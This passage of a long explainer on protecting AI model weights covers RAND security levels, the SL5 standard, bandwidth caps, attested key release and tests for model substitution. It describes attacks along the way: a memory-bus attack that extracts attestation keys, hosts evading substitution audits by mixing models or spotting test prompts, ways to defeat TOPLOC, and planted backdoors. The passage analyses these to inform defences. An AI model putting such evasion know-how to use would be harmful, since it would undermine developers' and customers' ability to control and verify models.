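| SL2 | Servers only, never laptops. Extra copies are allowed if they follow the same rules | The relevant development team, using hardware login keys |
| SL3 | A few centrally managed locations, on machines not shared with other organisations | A limited number of people, through software that makes copying difficult |
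| SL4 | Physically separate machines with a hardware limit on outgoing data | Only through special-purpose hardware that can't run arbitrary code |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, except for copies in production use | Nobody without supervision |

The biggest change for employees comes at SL3, the first level designed to stop insiders. At lower levels, people who work on a model can often read its files, and anyone who can read a file can copy it. At SL3, even authorised staff lose unrestricted access. RAND suggests three ways for them to keep working:

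- They can use a small set of functions that the security team has approved. For ordinary use, text goes in and text comes out. The team has to look for indirect leaks, because a function that returns a single weight seems harmless until somebody calls it a trillion times.
- They can run any code they like on a server that limits how much data comes out.
- They can work freely on isolated machines in a secure room, as long as no electronic devices enter or leave.

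Many existing research methods fit none of these, because popular tools for debugging models and studying their internal activity need full access to the weights.

RAND would allow at most 100 people to use the second method, 50 to use the third and 20 to make copies. Some of the experts it interviewed insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought a cut that deep was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

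At SL3, anyone who wants to make a full copy of the weights, for example to set up a new data centre, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. In the running example, each delivery to the cloud host, the agency and the evaluator would need this approval. RAND also says that no third-party service should have access to the weights at SL3, which is hard to reconcile with delivering them to a cloud host. A separate rule seems to allow such deliveries if the supplier's security is as good as the developer's.

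### Approval by two people

SL3 also requires at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code, such as the software that controls access to the weights. This stops a dishonest employee, or an outsider who has stolen one employee's login, from making a change alone.

A two-person approval rule does not protect the weights if the system offers a way around it. RAND mentions commands that force a change through, and direct access to files that bypasses the usual tools. An attacker could also take over two employees' computers, propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight. RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours to changes in the code that handles the weights, so that other people have time to notice and object.

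Two-person approval can stop both theft and alteration of model weights, but only if the developer requires it for copying them and for changing them. RAND recommends it for copying weights and changing sensitive code. A developer worried about tampering should also require it before anyone replaces a stored checkpoint.

### The SL5 Standard

In 2024, RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators, is trying to turn SL5 into something developers can build. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) came out in March as a preliminary version 0.1 and was updated in June. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1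 billion.

This version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

The design keeps the most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines. Each enclave occupies a single facility and has no direct network connection to any other enclave. Training, fine-tuning and answering prompts all happen inside the enclaves because they need the weights. Only code that the developer has tested and signed can run there, so researchers can't try out new code interactively. A larger network surrounds the enclaves and holds less sensitive research. It has no connection to the internet either.

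Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Transfers too large for this limit have to travel on encrypted disks or other physical media. Two people must approve critical operations involving the weights or their encryption keys, and at least one must hold the highest of five levels of staff clearance. The developer can enforce two-person approval with cryptography, for instance by splitting a key so that neither person can decrypt the weights alone. Thiergart and colleagues consider this especially important for private companies, which can't vet their staff as thoroughly as governments can. They leave open whether private vetting could ever be good enough for SL5.

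### How tight should the bandwidth cap be?

A cap on outgoing data limits how much a thief can take, even if nobody notices the theft. The standard doesn't set the size of the cap, and the June update still lists it as an open question.

The table applies different caps to the 1 TB model in the running example. The last column assumes that each user receives 50 tokens per second and that a token is about four bytes of text.

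| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 TB | Time to copy 100 GB | Users the model could answer at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB per second | 28 hours | 2.8 hours | 50,000 |
| 1 MB per second | 11.6 days | 28 hours | 5,000 |
| 100 kB per second | 116 days | 11.6 days | 500 |
| 1.6 kB per second | 20 years | 2 years | 8 |

The slowest rate, which RAND tentatively suggests for SL4, would let out no more than about 5% of the model's size in a year. The cap of 100 kB per second would let out the whole model three times a year.

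The table includes a 100 GB column because a thief may not need the whole terabyte. A 4-bit copy would take half as long and still work fairly well. Many large models also consist of partly separate networks called experts, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth the size of the files.

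A cap also has to apply to all users together. For the second of its SL3 methods, RAND suggests keeping total releases below 1% of the model's size per year, which is 10 GB here. But it also suggests giving approved researchers 1 GB a month each, with perhaps 50 accounts. Together they could take 600 GB a year and have a complete 4-bit copy in ten months.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about caps. Some called them incredibly useful and saw little harm to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging. Judging by the table, both sides could be right about different uses. A company whose own staff mostly read text from the model might manage with a cap of 100 kB per second, but a service with millions of customers could not.

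Thiergart and colleagues suggest that developers can stay within a tight cap on outbound data by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its responses before they leave the enclave, or by sending summaries of results instead of raw data. Caps are much less useful for small models, because a thief limited to 100 kB per second could still take a 10 GB model in 28 hours.

### The cost to training and releases

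The strictest parts of the standard would make it hard to train one model across several data centres. The sites have to keep exchanging updates to the weights, and each update can be as large as the model itself. At 100 kB per second, a single 1 TB update would take 116 days to send.

A courier who delivers 1 TB on disk every day averages 11.6 MB per second, over a hundred times the cap. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges on disk as a speculative way to run reinforcement learning across sites. But most training methods exchange updates far more often than once a day, and according to the standard, distributed training may prove infeasible. The task force is asking for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance connections could be secure enough to replace the disks.

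Releases would slow down too. The developer in the example can currently send its model to another data centre in 13 minutes. Under the standard, two people would have to approve the transfer and somebody would have to carry the disks. A day's delay may not matter for a major release, but it would matter for an urgent fix to a dangerous flaw.

These costs are easiest to justify for a model the developer keeps to itself. The standard's main example is a company close to automating its own AI research, whose model is valuable mostly for internal use. If the developer sells a model through a cloud host, another copy exists outside the enclave, and a thief would probably target that copy instead.

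### What does Anthropic say it does?

Anthropic, a leading developer, has responded to these proposals in its public plans. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October, it had built prototype environments and was running real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, but it had not focused on physical security to match. It planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

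Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, commits the company to maintaining or improving its existing ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic describes elsewhere as highly protective against most attackers who try to steal weights. For more dangerous models, such as those that could automate AI research, the policy recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4. But Anthropic won't commit to that level unless its competitors do.

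One argument is that if a careful developer stopped to build better defences, less careful ones would overtake it and the world might be no safer. This is a reasonable argument against one developer pausing alone, but a less convincing reason to delay better security, because keeping the weights safe also protects the developer's own investment. Still, the loss of productivity from better security could be large, and a company that accepted it alone would be at a disadvantage.

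Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, while the SL5 Task Force aims to reach Security Level 5 (SL5) in 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, predicts in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that on the current path, SL5 will probably arrive after AI can automate AI research.

Anthropic now also signs all the tokens that pass between its internal systems so that it can detect changes to them. This has exposed one rare, harmless error. By January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for signs of theft, sabotage or tampering with training. It aims to make other security improvements by July 2027.

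Outsiders can't easily judge these measures because Anthropic removes some details from the public version of its plans so that attackers can't use them, although its full-time employees can read the complete version. An incident from early 2026 suggests that its monitoring had gaps, at least around its suppliers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks until an outsider told Anthropic, which then contained the problem within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, but the contractors could use the models without them.

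### What does the law require?

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company policies like Anthropic's as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the most explicit about alteration. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders. But the law sets no minimum standard of security, so a developer with a weak plan could probably comply by publishing and following it. The word "unreleased" also leaves some doubt about whether this duty covers weights that a developer has already delivered to a cloud host.

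Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Theft or modification of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If somebody planted a backdoor in the weights and the developer found it before anyone was hurt, the developer might have no duty to report it under this part of the law. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended a broader definition that would include any theft or deliberate, malicious modification of a covered model's weights, whether or not it caused harm.

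New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles the Californian law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the infrastructure they run on. This duty began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply, and those that don't sign it must show that they comply in some other way. Signatories agree to keep a central record of every copy of their unreleased weights and to encrypt them in storage and in transit. The code mainly covers theft and unauthorised access or release, but it also covers sabotage by insiders, including AI models.

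US export rules no longer add much protection for model weights. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. General export controls and sanctions may still apply to a particular recipient. The rule restricted where weights could go and would have done little to stop anyone from changing them.

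The US government's technical standards agency, NIST, is working on more detailed guidance. As groundwork, it published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), in July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. The draft divides an AI data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, access and management, and compares it with the supercomputers that NIST's earlier guidance covers. It leaves buildings, staff and suppliers to other work. Private companies can choose whether to follow it, and it doesn't automatically apply to national security systems, which probably include the classified network of the agency in the running example.

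### Theft and alteration need different controls

Most of these rules and controls do more to prevent weights from being stolen than from being modified. Laws have started to mention modification, but they rarely specify how a developer should prevent or detect it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reviewed the most widely used security standards and found that they don't adequately cover the integrity of checkpoints. It recommends treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system.

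Keeping fewer copies of a model, giving fewer people access to them and running only signed code all make the model harder to steal or alter. A cap on outgoing data makes theft harder because a thief has to get hundreds of gigabytes out. It does nothing to prevent alteration, since planting a backdoor may only require getting a few kilobytes in.

To protect integrity, the SL5 Standard requires developers to hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it for attempts to poison the model. But Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening can't stop sophisticated attackers. Checking that nobody has changed the weights after training is much easier, and the rules could require more in this area.

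At SL3, RAND recommends that the developer keep a read-only reference copy of every program that protects the weights and frequently compare the running versions with it. RAND notes that developers could extend this to protect the integrity of the whole system. The developer could do the same for the weights by keeping the hash of each checkpoint where the training team can't edit it, and checking the files against it before signing.

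## Can a developer keep control of weights on a partner's machines?

Once a partner has the weights, the developer's internal controls no longer apply. A contract can forbid copying, but whoever runs a computer can normally read everything in its memory, including the unencrypted weights. In the running example, an administrator at the cloud host could copy the whole terabyte from a server while it was answering customers. NVIDIA describes theft by the owner of the infrastructure as the biggest risk for companies that supply models.

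Confidential computing, which shields a running program from the machine's own administrators, is a partial solution. The developer delivers the weights encrypted and releases the key only to a program it has approved, running on hardware that provides this protection.

### What the hardware does

A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical machine. The program that manages them, the hypervisor, can normally read their memory. Newer Intel and AMD server processors can also create a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never have, as Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. The hardware also detects attempts to alter the memory from outside. Security researchers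 call this a trusted execution environment, or TEE.

The protection has to extend to the GPUs, because they do most of the computation. NVIDIA's H100 and its newer data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode, in which the processor encrypts the data it sends to them. The weights are readable again once inside the GPU. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), a kind of firewall, rather than encryption, protects the GPU's memory.

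A TEE is also a safer place to check the weights for tampering while the model runs, because malicious software elsewhere on the server can't reach inside it. But a TEE wouldn't keep out a tampered library like Stojaczyk and Tinoco's, which ran inside the model's own process. The developer would have to detect the altered library before releasing the key.

### How the key reaches the right program

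In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open specification for this process. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the conditions for unlocking them. The most important condition is a list of approved "measurements", which are hashes of the software that may handle the weights. The developer signs the manifest together with a custodian, the organisation that runs the key service.

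Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, and an article by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, describe the exchange. For the cloud host in the example, it would work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them. A thief who copies the files on the way, or from the host's storage, can't use them without the key.
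2. The host starts the serving program in a TEE. The program asks the key broker, the custodian's server, for a challenge, which is a value the broker will accept only once. This prevents the host from recording the evidence of an honest start and reusing it after changing the software.
3. The processor, and the GPU if the manifest requires it, sign a statement containing the challenge, the measurement of the software and a new public key that the program has just created. The host can't secretly run a version of the program that saves the weights to disk, because that version would have a different measurement. Nor can it use an ordinary server, which has no suitable key to sign with. NVIDIA builds a private signing key into each GPU in the factory.
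4. The broker checks that the signatures trace back to the chip makers, that nobody has revoked the certificates, that the challenge is the one it issued and that the measurement is on the approved list. If anything doesn't match, it sends no key.
5. The broker encrypts the weights' key with the public key from the statement. Somebody who forwards valid evidence from another machine gets a reply they can't read, because only the program on that machine has the matching private key.
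6. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and loads the model.

The key to the weights might be only 32 bytes long, and the broker never handles the terabyte of weights. The developer's control over all 250 weight files therefore depends on the broker, a small server, releasing the key only when it should.

The developer's control also depends on what the approved program can do. A measurement shows which software is running but not whether it is safe. If the program can export the weights, it will still be able to after passing every check. Routine updates also add work, because even a small fix to the serving software changes its measurement, and the developer has to approve the new measurement before the host can use the updated software.

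### How well has OPAQUE tested it?

OPAQUE's public example tests the broker's logic. Siddique ran it with an approved measurement, and the broker released a placeholder key. Siddique then changed the measurement, as if somebody had modified the serving software, and the broker refused to release the key. The example is a single ordinary Python program with made-up evidence, so it involves no protected hardware or real weights.

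OPAQUE also publishes a suite of 91 checks, all of which pass. They cover the manifest's signatures, key release, custody while the model runs and the handling of models derived from the original. These checks use synthetic evidence too, and they don't verify GPU signatures, so a broker could pass all 91 and still have a serious bug in how it reads a real GPU's evidence.

The company reports that it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. This is better evidence that the method works in practice, though it comes from the company promoting it. A single H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the run on that GPU can't have involved a model nearly as large as the one in the example.

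A large model has to be spread over several GPUs, and the attestation doesn't yet cover everything that connects them. Yin and Wang tested a server with eight B300 GPUs, in which the host's software controls the switches between the GPUs. A customer can check the processor and the GPUs but can't get signed evidence of which switch software is running or how it routes the data. NVIDIA's confidential mode can encrypt the traffic between the GPUs, which should limit what a dishonest host could learn by misrouting it, but the developer would still have to trust part of the host's setup.

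### Who holds the key, and who builds the program?

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), published more than a year before OPAQUE's release, describes nearly the same exchange. It assumes the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host's operating system and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. Much of the paper is about two choices that can undermine the arrangement.

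The developer has to decide where to put the key service. The easiest option is the cloud host's own service, which may already be able to check a TEE's evidence. But the host could then bypass the rules and decrypt the weights, and an attacker who took over the developer's administrator account with the host could decrypt them by editing the access policy. A key service on the developer's own machines avoids these problems, though the developer has to build it securely and protect its connection to the outside world.

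The developer could also run the key service inside the TEE, so the key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic think RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 effectively include this, but it is hard to build because some TEEs cannot store a key permanently. WCM leaves the key with the custodian, so the protection depends on the custodian's security and honesty.

The other choice is who builds the program that handles the weights. If the cloud host builds it, the host could add a hidden way to copy the weights. If the developer builds it, the host and its customers might worry that the program copies their data. The paper recommends letting every party read the source code and repeat the build, much as Liu and Tsai proposed for quantized models.

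### Who uses it?

*OpenPcc* (2026) notes that Anthropic's paper came without a deployable implementation, and describes Apple's Private Cloud Compute as the most advanced system in use. But Apple designed that system mainly to keep users' data private, which is a different problem from protecting weights on a partner's machines.

Some companies now use confidential computing to protect weights at customers' sites. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists a joint project between Dell and the AI developer SpaceXAI, and another in which the speech company Deepgram protects its voice models. NVIDIA also publishes a detailed design for running proprietary models on customers' own servers, last updated in June 2026. The security company Fortanix supplies the key service for one version, and NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* reports a successful test on real hardware. The GPUs in that test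 have 96 GB of memory each, so even eight couldn't hold the 1 TB model.

The leading developers may soon use the same technology in their own data centres. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027.

### How much does it slow the model down?

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang found that a B300 in this mode multiplied large matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. Most of the slowdown comes from communication, because the processor has to encrypt the commands and data it sends to the GPU.

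Asad and Grunseid measured how much confidential mode slows a GPU server by running the same B200 server with the mode on and off. With it on, sending one command took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a simulated model that needed 181 commands for each round of tokens, a round took 2.4 times as long. When they packed all the commands into one batch that the GPU could work through by itself, the slowdown fell to 4%.

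The results for real models vary widely, mostly because some software sends many small commands and other software doesn't.

| Test | GPUs | Work | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | Running a 229-billion-parameter model, tuned software | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | The same model | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Running a smaller model, standard software | 35–39% |
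| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |
| NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* | B300s | Running a 397-billion-parameter model, tuned software | 1–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300s | Running several models | 13–27% |

All of these figures come from companies in the confidential computing business. Yin and Wang's are the least favorable, and they caution that most come from single runs. In one of their tests, changing one setting recovered 57% of the loss, which suggests that much of the gap between their results and NVIDIA's comes from software. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, found less than 1% extra delay for a 32-billion-parameter model with long inputs.

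Loading the model also takes longer. Yin and Wang measured about 11 GB per second from the processor to a B300, compared with 55 GB per second normally. If the developer's model is spread over eight GPUs, each receives 125 GB, which takes about 11 seconds instead of 2, assuming the rest of the server can keep up. Poorly suited software can make loading far slower. One 120-billion-parameter model took 287 seconds to load with the default program and 8.4 seconds with a program Yin and Wang had adapted.

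At a 3% loss of capacity, the cloud host would need about three extra servers for every hundred. That seems a small expense for keeping its administrators away from the weights. A host that turned on confidential mode without adjusting its software could lose a third of its capacity, and might well turn the mode off.

### Attacks on the hardware itself

A partner can physically open its servers as well as run the software on them. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced *TEE.fail*, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment costs less than $1,000. Earlier research had put the cost at around $170,000.

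The attack exposed secret keys from the confidential computing systems of both Intel and AMD. Some were attestation keys, which sign the evidence a broker relies on, taken from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. With the stolen keys, the researchers could run programs on NVIDIA GPUs without any protection and still pass the checks.

A partner with a stolen attestation key could defeat attested key release by signing a false statement that it was running the approved program. It would then receive the weights' key and could decrypt all the files. The broker couldn't detect the false statement, because the signature would be genuine. Pogorelec notes that WCM has this limit and that OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

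The chip makers don't plan to fix it. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says physical attacks are outside the scope of what its technology protects against, and SC Media reported that Intel doesn't intend to issue a fix either. This position is reasonable if the main concern is remote attackers, but it leaves out the threat a developer faces when the partner has the server in its own building. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list protection against physical attacks among RAND's conditions for using a TEE at SL4 and SL5, and by AMD's own account, its processors don't provide that protection.

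An attacker could also buy a server, extract its attestation key and use the key to imitate an approved machine elsewhere. The developer could prevent this by having the broker accept only the specific processors known to be in the partner's data centre. But this wouldn't help if the attacker could open one of the servers there, so the developer would also want locked cages, cameras and seals that show tampering.

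Even so, confidential computing makes theft considerably harder. A dishonest administrator at the cloud host, who could otherwise copy the weights from home, would need either to find a flaw in the software or to get into the data centre, fit a device inside a running server and know how to use it. That would deter most employees, but probably not an intelligence agency, and perhaps not a partner that had decided as an organisation to take the weights.

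### What can revocation do?

If the developer stops trusting a partner, it can tell the broker to refuse further requests for the key. The partner's servers then can't load the weights the next time they start. But NVIDIA says attestation is typically a one-time event at startup, so a server that is already running could keep using the weights until the partner switches it off.

WCM reduces this delay by requiring the serving program to renew its permission at regular intervals. If the permission lapses, the program must stop answering and erase its key. The program also needs a clock that is protected from the partner, who could otherwise slow it to keep the permission from expiring. Agentic AI Foundation adds that a program's record of erasing the key doesn't prove that the key is gone from memory. Even if the key is gone, the decrypted weights remain in the GPU until something overwrites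 them.

The developer has to choose how often partners must renew. If the cloud host must renew every hour, the developer can shut down the host's copies within about an hour, but a broker outage longer than an hour would also shut them down. Renewal is harder at the government agency because its network has no outside connection. Either the broker has to run inside the agency's network, where the agency could interfere with it, or somebody has to carry in signed renewals by hand. A longer interval would make hand delivery practical but would also slow revocation.

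Revoking old software's access to the key is just as important. Suppose version 3 of the serving program has a flaw that lets an attacker run code inside the TEE, and the developer releases version 4 to fix it. If version 3's measurement is still on the approved list, an attacker can start the old version, pass every check, receive the key and use the flaw to take the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave". The attack is similar to replaying an old signed model. The developer can prevent it by removing the old measurement from the list as soon as the partner has updated.

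Revocation cannot recover weights that somebody has already copied. If a partner has obtained the key, changing it protects only future deliveries, because the old key still opens the old files. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker without the key could keep stolen encrypted weights for years, hoping to steal the key later or break the encryption. The developer can limit the damage by encrypting each partner's copy with a different key, so that a key stolen from an evaluator doesn't open a cloud host's files.

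### Keeping the machines, or keeping the weights

The developer could avoid some of these problems by putting its own servers at the partner's site, with its own staff to run them. It could also withhold the weights and offer access only through an API.

| Arrangement | Who runs the machines | How the developer ends access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary delivery | Partner | By asking the partner to delete the files | The partner can copy the weights |
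| Attested key release | Partner | By refusing the key at the next start or renewal | Someone with physical access may defeat it |
| Developer's servers at the partner's site | Developer | By shutting down or removing the servers | Expensive, and the partner must host machines it doesn't control |
| API only | Developer or its cloud host | By closing the account | The partner's data leaves its site |

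NVIDIA makes a similar comparison in its design for customers' servers, saying that an API protects the model, open weights on the customer's machines protect the customer's data, and confidential computing protects both. That is fair for software attacks, but TEE.fail suggests it is too optimistic if the customer might be willing to open the server.

The developer could run its own servers at the partner's site. This would give it more control over who touches them, though the partner would still own the building and could force its way in. The developer could also use attested key release, so that the weights on a stolen server would be unreadable once it was switched off. The partner might object to having machines on its premises that it can't inspect, especially if the developer can connect to them remotely. The developer would also have to send trained staff to every site, which would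 be hard to justify for a small customer.

With an API, the partner never has the weights, and the developer can end access immediately. Distillation is still possible, as it is under all four arrangements.

The right choice depends on what each partner needs. In the running example, the cloud host is a good candidate for attested key release, because it has many administrators who must be kept away from the weights and it would risk its reputation by attacking its own hardware. The agency can't use an outside API on its classified network, so the developer would have to trust it with the weights or persuade it to accept servers run by the developer's staff. The evaluator probably shouldn't receive the files. It could run most tests through an API and visit the developer's offices for those that require access to the model's internal activity.

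## How can anyone tell which model a partner is running?

A cloud host can receive the right files, verify every hash and then answer its customers with a different model. In the running example, the host could keep all 250 signed weight files on disk while its servers run a 4-bit copy, a much smaller model or an altered one. Checking the files again would find nothing wrong. Customers see only text, and the developer can't access the host's accounts, so both have to judge which model is running without inspecting the servers.

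### Why a host might serve something else

The most common motive for swapping models is probably to save money. A 4-bit copy of the model needs half the memory, and a smaller model needs even less, but the host can still charge the same price. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a host may also reroute requests to another model when the one a customer asked for is busy.

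A host can also serve a model incorrectly by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's own service that went undetected for weeks. It stopped the model from choosing the most likely tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in answers to English prompts.

A malicious host, or an intruder on a host's servers, could serve a model with a backdoor or add hidden instructions to every prompt. Whatever the motive, customers don't get the model they paid for, and researchers may publish results about the wrong one. The developer may get the blame for poor answers. In the example, the evaluator's safety tests would also be weak evidence about the model that the host's customers use.

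### Comparing answers

The simplest tests compare the host's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Even two unaltered copies rarely produce identical answers, because the text is generated partly at random, so the tester has to compare many answers statistically.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed an influential early test of this kind. The tester sends the same prompts to both copies several times. For each pair of answers to a prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token, then calculates:

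distance = (average match within the reference answers) + (average match within the host's answers) − 2 × (average match between the two sets)

If both sets of answers come from the same model, the distance between them is close to zero. With about 10 answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts, the test typically detected an altered model 77.4% of the time, at a false alarm rate of 5%. The alterations included quantization and hidden watermarks in the text. The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

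In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each one company's service for one of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than $1. A failed test doesn't show whether the cause was quantization, a bug or something else. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this and states that the company didn't see the results before publication.

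Cai and colleagues found that tests like these often miss small changes. They trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their 8-bit versions, and the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The 8-bit versions also scored almost the same as the originals on benchmarks. Gao and colleagues' test detected 8-bit versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. It did better on larger models, but not if the host used the 8-bit version for only a fifth of its answers.

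A host could evade a test by using the real model for some answers and a cheaper one for the rest. It could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. It could withhold information that testers need, such as the probability the model gave each token or the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are.

Newer tests cope better with mixing. Suppose the host sends a fraction *ε* of requests to a substitute, and each of the substitute's answers gives it away with probability *q*. For a 95% chance of catching it, a tester needs about

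3 / (*ε* × *q*)

queries. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) applied a formula like this to a very small model whose 4-bit version handled a tenth of the requests. With a prompt that had many plausible answers, *q* was 0.42, so about 72 queries were enough. With a more predictable prompt, *q* fell to 0.06, which was too close to the false alarm rate to be useful. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, also detected 10% substitution, with a few hundred requests. Their test met its target for false alarms on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints they tried.

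A tester doesn't need the weights if the developer runs an API that can serve as the reference. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, asked models to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the pattern of choices over 250 requests can help identify the model. For the four models whose costs they analysed, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time, at a cost of 0.3 to 4.8 cents. But the substitutes were all different models, which are easier to detect than a compressed copy of the same one. For some models, even a small change in settings made the test wrongly report a substitution.

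Miao and colleagues designed their test for resellers, which pass requests on to other companies' models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers and found that one sold services labelled GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini whose answers differed measurably from the official ones. The paper also warns that passing such a test doesn't prove a seller is honest, because the test covers only the prompts the tester sent.

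### Moonshot's checks of its vendors

Moonshot AI publishes comparisons of the companies that serve its Kimi models, focusing on tool calls, in which a model uses another program to do something such as run a search. *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each vendor and measures how closely the vendor's model matches Moonshot's own API on when to make a tool call, and how many of the calls are in the correct format.

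In the 15 November 2025 results for one Kimi K2 model, 12 of the 14 other services and software packages reached the 80% agreement that Moonshot considers acceptable. Groq scored 69.5% and Nebius 50.6%. The format results varied more. Five of the 14 formatted every call correctly, while six formatted between 72% and 76% of calls correctly.

Many of these failures were probably honest mistakes. Two of the six low scores on format came from vLLM and SGLang, free programs that many hosts use to run models. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Moonshot's results and advises users to get versions of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates. A host with an old template could therefore have the right weights and still score badly.

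Moonshot AI released a broader set of checks with Kimi K2.6 in 2026. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported to incorrect settings. The new checks include long mathematics problems, which can expose quantization damage that shorter tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also gives vendors early access to new models so they can fix problems before release.

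Publishing the results gives vendors a reason to improve. But Moonshot competes with them by selling its own API. Half of the original test questions are also public, so a dishonest vendor could recognise them. The programme is better suited to finding mistakes than to catching deliberate cheating.

### Checking the numbers behind the answers

A checker can learn much more from a model's internal numbers than from its text. A checker with the genuine weights can run the host's prompt and answer through the model and compare the resulting numbers with the host's. This is faster than generating the answer because the checker already has all the tokens and can process them together.

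As with quantization, rounding differs from one machine to another, so the numbers never match exactly and an ordinary hash is useless. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, because rounding affects them least. The host records these values in 258 bytes once every 32 tokens. The checker recalculates them and counts how many differ substantially.

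On honest machines, at most 28 of the 128 values differed. When the researchers secretly added instructions to the prompt, at least 67 differed, even if the instruction was only a few words about praising tacos. They set the limit at 38 and had no false alarms or misses in their tests. But they warn that 8-bit calculations are hard to tell from 16-bit ones, and that slight fine-tuning is even harder to detect.

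*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used TOPLOC to check computers run by strangers who were helping to train a model. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the text. The computers' owners didn't know which answers would be checked, so they had a reason to be honest about all of them.

A host can still get around TOPLOC by generating the answer with a model that takes less compute, running the finished text through the real model and submitting the real model's values. The values will match, because TOPLOC shows only that the real model processed the text, not that it generated it.

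Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of words. A model gives every possible next token a score. Common software then adds some random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

total = score + temperature × noise

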